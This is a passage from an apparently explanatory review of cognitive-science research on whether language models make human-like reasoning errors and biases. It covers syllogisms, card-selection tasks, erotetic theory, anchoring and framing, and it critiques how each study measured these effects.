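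Another shared error comes from the order of the terms. When the premises go from A to B and then from B to C, people prefer conclusions that go from A to C, even though the order doesn't affect which conclusions are valid. All four PaLM 2 models showed the same bias, somewhat more strongly than people did. This bias may contribute to the fallacy about artists and chemists, where the premises go from artists to bakers to chemists but the only valid conclusion, "some chemists are not artists", goes from chemists to artists.

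Eisape and colleagues also compared the models with mReasoner, a program that simulates human reasoning. It represents a few individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them, and sometimes searches for a counterexample. The researchers ran 923 versions with different settings. Larger PaLM 2 models gave answers closer to those of the versions that often searched for counterexamples, even among wrong answers alone. Llama 2's wrong answers showed no such trend, so the trend may be specific to PaLM 2.

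### The missing answer "nothing follows"

For the other 37 pairs of premises, the right answer is "nothing follows". If some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists, for instance, the artists who bake may be different people from the chemists who bake. People give this answer reluctantly, but PaLM 2 hardly ever gave it, so its accuracy on these pairs was close to zero.

The 75% figure excludes all of these failures. A model that gets 75% of the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion right, and none of the 37 without one, has an accuracy of about 32% over the whole set. People do much better on the 37 pairs, getting 41% of them right in six older experiments, according to a review cited in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024). Someone who gets half of the 27 and 41% of the 37 right scores about 45% overall. The comparison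 is rough because the two human figures come from different experiments. Still, PaLM 2 was better than people only at choosing a conclusion when one existed.

Leaving out the 37 pairs also favors a reasoner that never answers "nothing follows", because it can't wrongly give that answer when there is a valid conclusion, as people sometimes do. PaLM 2 was in effect choosing among eight options, while people were choosing among nine.

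The failure also raises doubts about how the models reached their correct answers. Someone who understands an argument should be able to tell when the premises are not enough. A model could instead choose a conclusion that resembles the premises, using an old psychological rule of thumb called the atmosphere heuristic:

- If either premise is negative, choose a negative conclusion.
- If either premise is about "some", choose a conclusion about "some".

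This heuristic gives the right answer to the problem about bakers, on which people did barely better than chance. But it also leads from "no artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists" to the invalid conclusion that no artists are chemists, and it never produces "nothing follows". Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi found that the answers of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta, fit this heuristic. Other processes could give the same answers, so this doesn't prove that the model was using it.

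The researchers tested several sizes of LLaMA and of Pythia, a family of smaller open models. On the pairs of premises from which nothing follows, the best model reached 32.5%. Instruction tuning helped with these pairs but made the models worse on the pairs with a valid conclusion. Worked examples did not help. Even after seeing five solved problems of exactly the same form as the test problem, LLaMA-3 8B and the largest Pythia model tested failed to answer "nothing follows", although they could have copied it from the examples.

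Eisape and colleagues also tried showing PaLM 2 one conclusion at a time and asking whether it was valid. If the model rated none of the eight conclusions as more likely valid than not, they counted its answer as "nothing follows". The models then gave this answer for a substantial share of the 37 pairs, but became less accurate on the other 27. So PaLM 2 could sometimes recognise that a conclusion did not follow, but rarely did so when choosing from a list.

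### Syllogisms in 2025 and 2026

The strongest models of 2025 made almost no mistakes on a similar test of validity. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 14 models 160 arguments. Forty were adapted from psychology experiments, and the rest were versions of those 40 with the terms replaced by invented words, the premises reordered, or both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99.6% of the time, and five other models scored above 95%. The weakest, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 52%, about the same as guessing.

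Some of the arguments had premises that contradict common knowledge, such as "All mammals walk", which implies that whales walk. The four best models were right at least 97% of the time when belief and logic conflicted, and their accuracy was less than two percentage points higher when belief and logic agreed. They also gave the same answer to all four versions of an argument in at least 95% of cases. Memorised answers to the published arguments would not easily explain this consistency, since half of the versions used invented words.

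Poddar and colleagues conclude that most of the 14 models still have a belief bias, but their measure is unreliable for the weaker ones. It subtracts a model's accuracy on arguments where belief and logic conflict from its accuracy on arguments where they agree, and it counts conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. As a result, most of the "agree" arguments are invalid and most of the "conflict" arguments are valid. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the "agree" arguments and 26% on the "conflict" arguments, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest reported bias at 47 points, accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so its score may just reflect a reluctance to accept any argument.

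They also report that the best models are near chance at judging plausibility, but they never asked the models about plausibility. They compared the models' answers about validity with labels for plausibility. A perfect logician's answers about validity would match those labels 51% of the time.

The near-perfect scores don't have this problem, because a model that is right on almost every argument makes too few errors to show much bias. But the older fallacies remain largely untested. The models judged one conclusion at a time, a format that had already helped PaLM 2. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether the remaining errors were the ones people make.

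For some syllogisms, what counts as an error depends on whether every term is assumed to have members. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 24 forms of argument that are valid in traditional logic. Nine of them are invalid in modern logic, which allows terms with no members. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected these nine and accepted the other fifteen every time, in both English and Chinese. Its accuracy was therefore 100% by the modern convention but 62.5% by the traditional one, which most psychology experiments use.

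The same ambiguity may affect earlier results. *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* (Zong and Lin, 2024) reports that GPT-4o got more than half of the problems wrong on two forms that are valid only if their terms are non-empty. One is the form of the argument about labradors, canines and dogs. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct by the modern convention.

A model can also score very high while reasoning very poorly. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model from Alibaba, scored 100% in English by the traditional convention because it accepted every argument. The test contained no arguments that are invalid under both conventions, so it could not show whether a model accepts ordinary fallacies.

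Content still affected some of the most advanced models that Zang and colleagues tested. Judging from the reported scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepted about 3% of the nine disputed forms in English when the subject term had members, but about 96% when it had none, as with unicorns. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rose from about 20% to 58%. These shifts are in the wrong direction, because a conclusion about "some unicorns" is false if there are no unicorns. This effect differs from belief bias because the models were more willing to accept conclusions about things that don't exist.

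### The four cards in 2026

The advantage of realistic rules on the selection task has lasted longer. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 problems about what someone must or must not do and 80 with arbitrary rules. A typical "must" rule is that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. The models could choose any number of cards, and an answer counted only if it included both correct cards and no others. These are the results for five of the nine models without worked examples:

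| | "Must" rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning model) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning model) | 68% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |

All nine models did better on "must" rules than on arbitrary ones with every prompt tested. The best models were also far more accurate on arbitrary rules than people usually are. Abe and colleagues tested only models, so the human figures come from earlier experiments. The "must" rules also described more familiar situations than the arbitrary ones, so the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from the word "must" and how much from familiarity.

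The study also tested why models choose the wrong cards. With the rule "if there is a D, there is a 3", a person who chooses D and 3 may be looking for examples that confirm the rule, or may just be choosing the cards it mentions, a habit called matching bias. Adding "not" to the rule helps tell these explanations apart. If the rule is that a D never has a 3 on the other side, the 3 card could break the rule, so D and 3 is the correct choice. A person looking for confirming examples would choose the 7 instead of the 3. In earlier experiments, people still tended to choose the cards mentioned in the rule, which supports matching bias.

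Abe and colleagues conclude that the models' errors also look like matching, and this describes some models well. With arbitrary rules, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly chose the card that fits the second half of the rule 50% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on the card, but only 15% of the time when it did not. The reasoning models showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers note as an exception. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5% and 25%. That model still did worse with arbitrary rules, as people do, but its mistakes with them were not the typical human ones.

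On these tasks, the strongest models of 2025 had lost most of the belief bias seen in earlier models, but even good reasoning models still did better when the rules were realistic. There is less evidence on whether models commit the same fallacies as people. Neither Poddar and colleagues nor Zang and colleagues asked models to choose among all nine conclusions, the format in which PaLM 2 made the same mistake as people about the artists and chemists.

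## Do the mistakes become more human as models become more capable?

The larger PaLM 2 models beat people on many syllogisms but still made the mistake about the artists and chemists. Researchers at Oxford have suggested that this is part of a wider trend, in which better models increasingly make the mistakes people make. They expected the trend because of a theory that the same mental procedure produces both good and bad reasoning.

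### Reasoning by question and answer

In *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013) proposed that people reason by raising questions and answering them as directly as they can. A premise with "or" raises the question of which alternative is true. People treat the next premise as the answer, keep the alternatives that fit it best and forget the rest. This saves effort, but it can discard an alternative that is still possible.

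Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, illustrate the theory with a problem about cards:

- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people say yes. According to the theory, they get there in three steps:

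1. The first premise raises a question: is this the situation with Mary's ace and someone's king, or the one with John's queen and someone's jack?
2. "Sally has a king" sounds like an answer, because there is a king in the first situation and none in the second.
3. They keep the first situation, drop the second, and conclude that Mary has an ace.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose Sally has a king, John has a queen, Bill has a jack and Mary has only a two. The second half of the first premise is true, so the whole premise is true, and Sally has a king, but Mary has no ace. The first premise allows Sally to have a king even when only its second half is true.

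In simple cases, the rule for choosing between alternatives is a count. If γ is the set of statements in an alternative and δ is the set of statements in the new premise, the reasoner keeps whichever alternatives have the largest overlap, |γ ∩ δ|. Here the king gives the first alternative an overlap of one, and the second has none. (The full theory has extra rules for matching "another player has a king" with "Sally has a king".)

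The reasoner avoids the mistake by first asking another question about each situation, namely whether Sally has a king. John's situation then splits into two versions, one where Sally has a king and one where she doesn't. The second premise now fits Mary's situation and one version of John's equally well, so the reasoner keeps both and can't conclude that Mary has an ace.

In the theory, a conclusion is in erotetic equilibrium if no further question would overturn it. Koralus has proved that such conclusions are correct by the standards of classical logic. But reaching equilibrium can take a lot of work, because each yes-or-no question can double the number of alternatives. Ten questions could turn one alternative into 1,024.

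The same procedure also produces valid inferences. Given "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", the alternatives are an ace with a king, or no ace. The second premise matches only the first alternative, so there is a king. No further question would change this conclusion.

If the theory is right, a language model could learn human fallacies from text that contained only correct inferences, because it could learn the shortcut that produces the fallacies. It wouldn't need to copy bad inferences that people wrote down, although the inheritance argument assumed that models do.

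Studies of people provide independent evidence for the theory. People make this kind of mistake less often when the premises come in the opposite order. The theory predicts this, because a premise can't answer a question that hasn't been raised yet. *Illusory inferences* (Mascarenhas and Koralus, 2015) reports four experiments in which premises with "some" led to similar fallacies. Mascarenhas and co-workers also produced the error, in a weaker form, with entirely visual premises, which suggests that people aren't simply misreading the word "or".

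### Three GPT models and 61 problems

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, were the first to argue that GPT models were converging on human reasoning in both its successes and failures. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 61 problems from Koralus's book on reasoning, including versions of the Linda problem and Wason's four cards. In one condition the model had to say what followed from the premises, and in the other whether a given conclusion followed.

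The share of problems on which a model gave the theory's predicted answer in at least one condition, whether that answer was right or wrong, was 59% for GPT-3, 77% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for GPT-4. When the models had to produce their own conclusions, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Correct | Predicted fallacy | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 34 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29 | 20 | 12 |
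| GPT-4 | 39 | 21 | 1 |

GPT-4 produced nearly twice as many of the predicted fallacies as GPT-3, and almost no other errors. One of its answers closely resembled the theory's account. The first premise was that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. The second was that Jane is kneeling by the fire. GPT-4 replied that the first part of the either-or statement must be true, so Jane is looking at the TV.

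The trend largely disappeared when the models only had to judge a conclusion. GPT-3 accepted the predicted fallacy on 18% of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 23% and GPT-4 on 20%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But acceptance of correct conclusions rose from 48% for GPT-3 to 72% for GPT-4. So GPT-4 often produced fallacies that it would not have accepted if asked to judge them, much as PaLM 2 could sometimes reject a conclusion that it would have chosen from a list.

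The sample was also small, with three models from one company and one answer to each problem in each condition. Koralus had developed the theory and chosen the problems for his book, and some of the predictions about people were untested extrapolations.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also tested the theory's remedy for the fallacies, which was to tell the models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. This prevented 14 of GPT-3.5's 17 fallacies, while an instruction to reason step by step prevented 4. For GPT-4, the strongest model, the remedy prevented 7 of 19 fallacies and the step-by-step instruction prevented 8.

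### Thirty-eight models and 383 problems

Richardson and colleagues, who include Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, ran a much larger test. Their program takes standard forms of argument, alters them at random by adding or negating statements, and combines them into new problems. It keeps a problem only if the theory predicts that people will draw an invalid conclusion from it. The researchers generated 400 problems, removed 17 that did not meet the requirements, and gave the other 383 to 38 models, ranging from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

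The problems were about such things as imaginary chemical elements and magical creatures, so knowledge of the world was little help. One had these premises:

- Moon 2 either can or can't be seen with the naked eye.
- Either asteroid B or moon 2 can be seen with the naked eye.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This does not follow, because the asteroid might be visible and moon 2 not. The first premise is true whatever the facts are, so it should not affect the conclusion. According to the theory, it does, because it raises the question of whether moon 2 is visible, and the second premise mentions only one of the two answers.

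The models could answer in their own words, and the prompt said that possibly nothing followed. GPT-4.1 mini, which did not see the premises, translated each answer into formal notation. A logic program then checked whether the answer followed from the premises. If it didn't, the researchers checked whether the theory predicted that people would accept it, and if so they counted it as a human-like fallacy. For each model they calculated

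fallacy rate = human-like fallacies ÷ all logically incorrect answers.

The measure of capability was each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Models with higher scores tended to have higher fallacy rates. The correlation between the rankings by score and by fallacy rate was ρ = 0.360 (p = 0.0265), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between fallacy rate and estimated training compute, which was available for 19 of the models, was 0.489.

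Capability had no detectable relationship with accuracy (r = 0.004). The models were right 40.6% of the time on average, with a range of 18.6% to 91.7%.

### A larger share of errors is not a larger number

A model's fallacy rate is the share of its errors that are human-like, so it can rise even when the number of those errors falls. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong and 12 of its errors are human-like, while another gets 20 wrong and 8 are human-like. The second model has a fallacy rate of 40%, compared with 20% for the first, even though it makes four fewer fallacies.

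Better models were not more accurate on these problems, so if a larger share of their errors were fallacies, they should have produced more fallacies on average. But Richardson and colleagues found no significant correlation between capability and the proportion of all answers that were fallacies. The Oxford HAI Lab, where the research took place, has presented the work under the title "Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors". The results support this title only in the sense that fallacies make up a larger share of stronger models' errors.

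Oddly, accuracy didn't improve at all, and the scoring may be part of the reason. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the premises, even if it was uninformative, so "nothing follows" was always correct, and so was repeating a premise. A model that answered "nothing follows" to every problem would have scored 100%, while one that attempted an informative conclusion risked being wrong. Richardson and colleagues suggest the test might have been too easy to show an improvement, but that is hard to reconcile with an average of 40.6%.

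The models also had little room to think. The prompts printed in the study include an instruction to answer immediately, and reasoning models could use at most 2,400 tokens for their chain of thought. A model with time to check each alternative might avoid many of these errors, since according to the theory, asking further questions prevents them.

The program kept only problems that should produce a fallacy, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They also can't show whether models increasingly share people's successes, which is the other half of the 2023 claim. No people took the test, so "human-like" here means "predicted by the theory". That is reasonable for short problems like the one about the moon, but some problems had five premises, and no one knows how people would answer them.

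Finally, the correlation is modest, with a straight line through the results accounting for about 13% of the variation in fallacy rates between models. The p-value is also calculated as if the 38 models were independent, although 15 came from OpenAI or Anthropic and models from the same company often share training data and methods. Richardson and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they mention two possibilities. Stronger models may learn from more examples of faulty human reasoning, or training on human preferences may make models reason more alike.

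### Reversing the premises

The premise-order test is better evidence that models resemble people, because the order of the premises is logically irrelevant. Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises of the problems on which a model had committed a predicted fallacy. GPT-4.5 then gave logically correct answers to 68% of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 50%. Across the 38 models, the figure ranged from 20% to 88%, and the effect was statistically significant for 27.

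Some of these answers would probably have changed anyway. A model whose answers vary will get some problems right the second time even with the premises in the same order, and in the researchers' printed example, the reversed version also had a different cover story. The significance tests are more informative than the percentages because they compare fallacy rates in the two orders. They show that premise order affects most of the models in the direction the theory predicts, but not that the models use the theory's procedure, since any system that gives extra weight to the latest premise might behave similarly.

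### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in that test date from spring 2025. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined errors in a different kind of reasoning, with more recent models and a large set of human answers. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a hidden change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The solver fills in the grid freely, so many different wrong answers are possible.

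To find the rule behind a wrong answer, the researchers started with a computer program that solves the puzzle and had a language model make small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid. They found such programs for about half of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the models' errors. They then trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether a person or a model had made the error.

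| | Puzzles solved | How well classifiers told its errors from people's (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfectly) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low and medium effort | 25% and 51% | 0.68–0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 72% | 0.57–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58–0.61 |

People solved about 60% of the puzzles on a single attempt. The classifiers could reliably recognise errors by models that did worse than people, but not errors by models that did better. This supports the Oxford group's claim about the mix of errors. It is stronger evidence in one respect, because gpt-oss-120b is the same model at every level of effort, and more reasoning made its errors both rarer and harder to distinguish from human ones. However, the better models also made fewer errors, so any remaining difference is harder to detect.

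People and models often got different puzzles wrong. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models.

In everyday reasoning, the strongest models are becoming less like people overall. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short problems with two possible answers. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models often choose "warmer", although the soup isn't on the stove. Across all the problems, people were right 71% of the time. The model that best matched their pattern of right and wrong answers, Gemma 4 12B, was right 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) matched people less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

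This is consistent with the results on ARC. Studdiford and Lupyan compared all the answers, so a model that made few mistakes could not look very human, while LeGris and colleagues compared only the errors. A model's answers can therefore become less human overall while its remaining mistakes become more human.

Models can also become less like people as they get better at their training task. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that, as language models have become better at predicting the next word, their predictions have become less useful for explaining how people read, because the models now predict words much better than readers do. Some models also interpret "if" more strictly than people do. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people and found that some models followed the logical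 definition exactly and missed what a speaker would normally imply.

Whether the mistakes become more human may depend on the type of question. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that larger and more advanced versions gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, but more rational answers to questions about what is likely to be true.

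## Do models share human errors of judgement, and does longer reasoning remove them?

Many well-known human biases affect estimates and choices rather than deductions. In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. In framing, people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. In loss aversion, people turn down good bets because they give a possible loss more weight than an equal gain. If models pick up human errors from text, they should show these biases too. If the biases come from quick, intuitive thinking, as the two-process account holds, a model that reasons for longer should show them less.

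### How researchers score a bias

Some test questions have one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Researchers count how often a model gives the right answer, the tempting one, or some other wrong one.

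Other questions have no single right answer, such as how much of a budget to spend on training. For these, researchers compare the answers to a neutral prompt with the answers to the same prompt plus an irrelevant cue. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses the score

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_C is the average answer to the neutral prompt, μ_T is the average answer with the cue, and n is the number of options on the scale. The factor k is +1 if the cue makes people's answers go up and −1 if it makes them go down.

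Suppose a model chooses the training budget on an 11-point scale, where option 1 is 0% and option 11 is 100%. With the neutral prompt its average answer is option 5.0, or 40%. A second prompt first asks whether the share should be above or below 90%, and the average rises to option 6.6, or 56%. People's estimates also rise after a high number, so k = 1 and

s = (6.6 − 5.0) / 10 = 0.16.

If the prompt mentioned 10% instead, people's estimates would fall, so k would be −1 and a drop from 5.0 to 3.4 would also score 0.16. A score of zero means the cue had no effect, and a negative score means it moved the model's answer in the opposite direction to people's.

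Kraishan took his questions from a benchmark that Simon Malberg and co-workers published in 2025. It covers 30 biases with 30,000 tests set in 200 management scenarios. Malberg's team tested 20 models with it and reported human-like biases across the models, though not on every test. For example, people tend to prefer things as they are, but the models' answers on average favored change.

The method works only if the cue is irrelevant. A number from a reliable source is evidence, so it is sensible to move an estimate towards it.

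### Intuitive errors became common and then rare

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published one of the first studies to treat a language model as a participant in psychology experiments. On classic problems, GPT-3 showed a framing effect and, like most people, judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It did as well as people or better on many of the tasks, but small changes in wording could make its performance much worse.

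Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, for these errors. They wrote 150 new puzzles of three kinds and gave them to people as well as to the models. One kind was modelled on the bat and ball. In a puzzle of another kind, a patch of moss doubles in size every day and covers a rock after 264 days. It covers half the rock after 263 days, but the tempting answer is 132.

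| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models gave the tempting answer in less than 5% of their responses, because they rarely understood the question. A mid-sized version of GPT-3 gave it in 21% of responses, and the largest versions in 70% to 90%. In an earlier draft of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), the average for the largest versions was 84.5%, but that figure also includes 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills.

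Unlike GPT-3, the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning. To test whether this explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, while its share of tempting but wrong answers rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. So most of the improvement did not depend on written reasoning. GPT-3 also improved after it was given 30 solved examples, with its accuracy on new puzzles of the bat-and-ball type rising from 0% to 78%.

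Other models of the time made mistakes that people don't usually make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models 12 classic tasks, ten times each. GPT-4 did best, reaching the right answer by sound reasoning 69% of the time. In every model, most wrong answers differed from the typical human error, which made up about a third of GPT-3.5's mistakes and about a fifth of GPT-4's. Some answers had correct reasoning but the wrong conclusion, and the same model often gave different answers to the same question.

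The models' human-like errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Judging from the published scores, Claude 2 made the usual human mistake on the Linda problem at least seven times out of ten, and GPT-3.5 at least six. Google's Bard made the usual mistake on the four-card problem every time. Most people give the same wrong answers to these problems, so the results fit the prediction that models inherit the errors people share.

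### Famous puzzles and new ones

A model may do well on classic tests only because the solutions were in its training data. Changing the numbers and objects reduces this problem, but a model could still recognise the pattern. This could apply to Hagendorff and colleagues' 150 puzzles, which were all variations on three famous ones.

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found that the newest models they tried no longer made the usual errors on classic tests. They then tested eight models from early 2026, each with and without explicit reasoning, on less familiar problems. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises in probability but only 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. The best, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on the counterintuitive set.

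The researchers also disguised some famous puzzles by giving them a new story. Accuracy was almost perfect on most of the originals and on average over 20% lower on the disguised versions. One disguised puzzle was based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show hides a car behind one of three doors and animals behind the others. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show an animal. The player doubles the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining door.

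In the new version, both animals are sheep, and the player wants one particular sheep, which a billionaire will pay a great deal to get back. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens a door with a sheep at random. It turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three equally likely cases:

- The player's door hides the valuable sheep. The host has to show the ordinary one.
- The player's door hides the car. The host shows the ordinary sheep half the time.
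- The player's door hides the ordinary sheep. The host can't show it.

The first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, so the player should keep the original door. Several models said to switch because they were familiar with the famous version of the puzzle, where switching is right.

Avena and colleagues conclude that models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. Their evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that scores on famous puzzles overstate how well models handle unfamiliar ones. The 59% average includes models answering without explicit reasoning, which generally did worse. The study also had no human participants for comparison. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise, so the true effect of familiarity may be larger than 20%.

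The same study tested a different cue, a wrong answer suggested by the user. A wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 11%, and one with an argument written by the researchers reduced it by 7%. When the argument came from another model's failed attempt, accuracy fell by 34%. Explicit reasoning did not clearly reduce these effects.

Newer models do well on some fresh problems. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new descriptions of people in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide, and keeps a list of every bird he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (set to high effort) on average rated such combinations as less probable than their less likely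 part, consistent with the conjunction rule, though these averages could hide individual violations. Jhang cites another 2026 study in which 19% of GPT-5's judgements broke the rule, compared with 59% of people's.

Jhang's models also did almost perfectly on new problems about base rates, which people often ignore. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 90 with the disease and 990 without it will test positive, so someone who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having the disease. These problems state all the numbers needed, so they test whether a model can apply Bayes' rule when it is obvious that it should.

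### Condemning other people for using base rates

People can use base rates and still disapprove when someone else does. In experiments that Jack Cao and co-workers published in 2019, people thought an unknown doctor was more likely to be a man than a woman. Yet when "Person X" heard that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor, they disapproved, and many called the statement sexist.

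Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the main test, each model estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot of a plane, before and after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. Both models updated their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After some unrelated questions, they rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1 on all four scales.

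Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' own estimates partly justify their ratings. In an earlier experiment in the study, both models almost always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If only doctors perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it must both be doctors, and Person X is wrong. People usually allowed that a few nurses might perform surgery, in which case the base rate still matters slightly.

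The evidence of a double standard is better for other jobs. Many people who put out a fire are not firefighters, so the share of men in the profession could matter more for that judgement. The models also condemned Person X for judgements about firefighters and butchers, whereas people were more lenient about these than about doctors. But in those experiments the models did not first make a similar estimate themselves. Whatever the explanation, both models disapproved of Person X as people did, but more strongly.

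### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Kraishan tested whether longer reasoning makes models less biased. He chose 30 short management scenarios from Malberg's benchmark, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models from four families. Each reasoning model had a counterpart that answered without reasoning, which for GPT-5.1 was the same model with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models could reason for up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens before answering. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version of each question, which took 12,350 calls to the models.

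The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Kraishan measured the size of each bias by |s|, which ignores its direction. On average, |s| was 0.031 higher for the reasoning models, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so a large benefit from reasoning is unlikely on these questions. No model's biases reliably shrank as the model used more tokens.

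Only anchoring went in the human direction. These are the average scores across all models and settings, with p-values corrected for testing six biases:

| | Average score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 |
| Availability (relying on examples that come easily to mind) | −0.035 | .256 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.070 | .197 |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.139 | .227 |
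| Framing | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 |

Anchoring shifted answers about 1.6 options towards the anchor on an 11-point scale. Framing shifted them more than three options in the opposite direction to the shift seen in people. Only these two results are statistically reliable. The scores for escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion were negative in all seven models, but each bias was tested with five questions, so one or two unusual questions could account for these scores.

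The negative scores also make the main comparison harder to interpret. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised the expected payoff would produce the same reversal on the loss-aversion questions. If so, |s| counts rational choices as a large bias. Loss aversion had the largest scores and contributed roughly a third of the average |s|, so a model could look more biased because it had become more rational. The anchoring result doesn't have this problem, and more reasoning did not reduce anchoring either.

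The models didn't reason for long. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limits and averaged between about 1,000 and 1,600. The results therefore cover a narrow range of reasoning lengths, and for GPT-5.1 they only compare a little reasoning with none. All seven models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may reason for much longer on a hard problem.

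A simple instruction may work better than more tokens. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions. The average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and was not quite significant (p = .057). Other instructions have had mixed results. When Bini and colleagues asked models to think like a rational investor, the models' answers became slightly more rational. In *CogBias* (2026), instructions to avoid bias raised accuracy on framing questions by about 7 percentage points but lowered it by 21 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

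### Why studies of framing disagree

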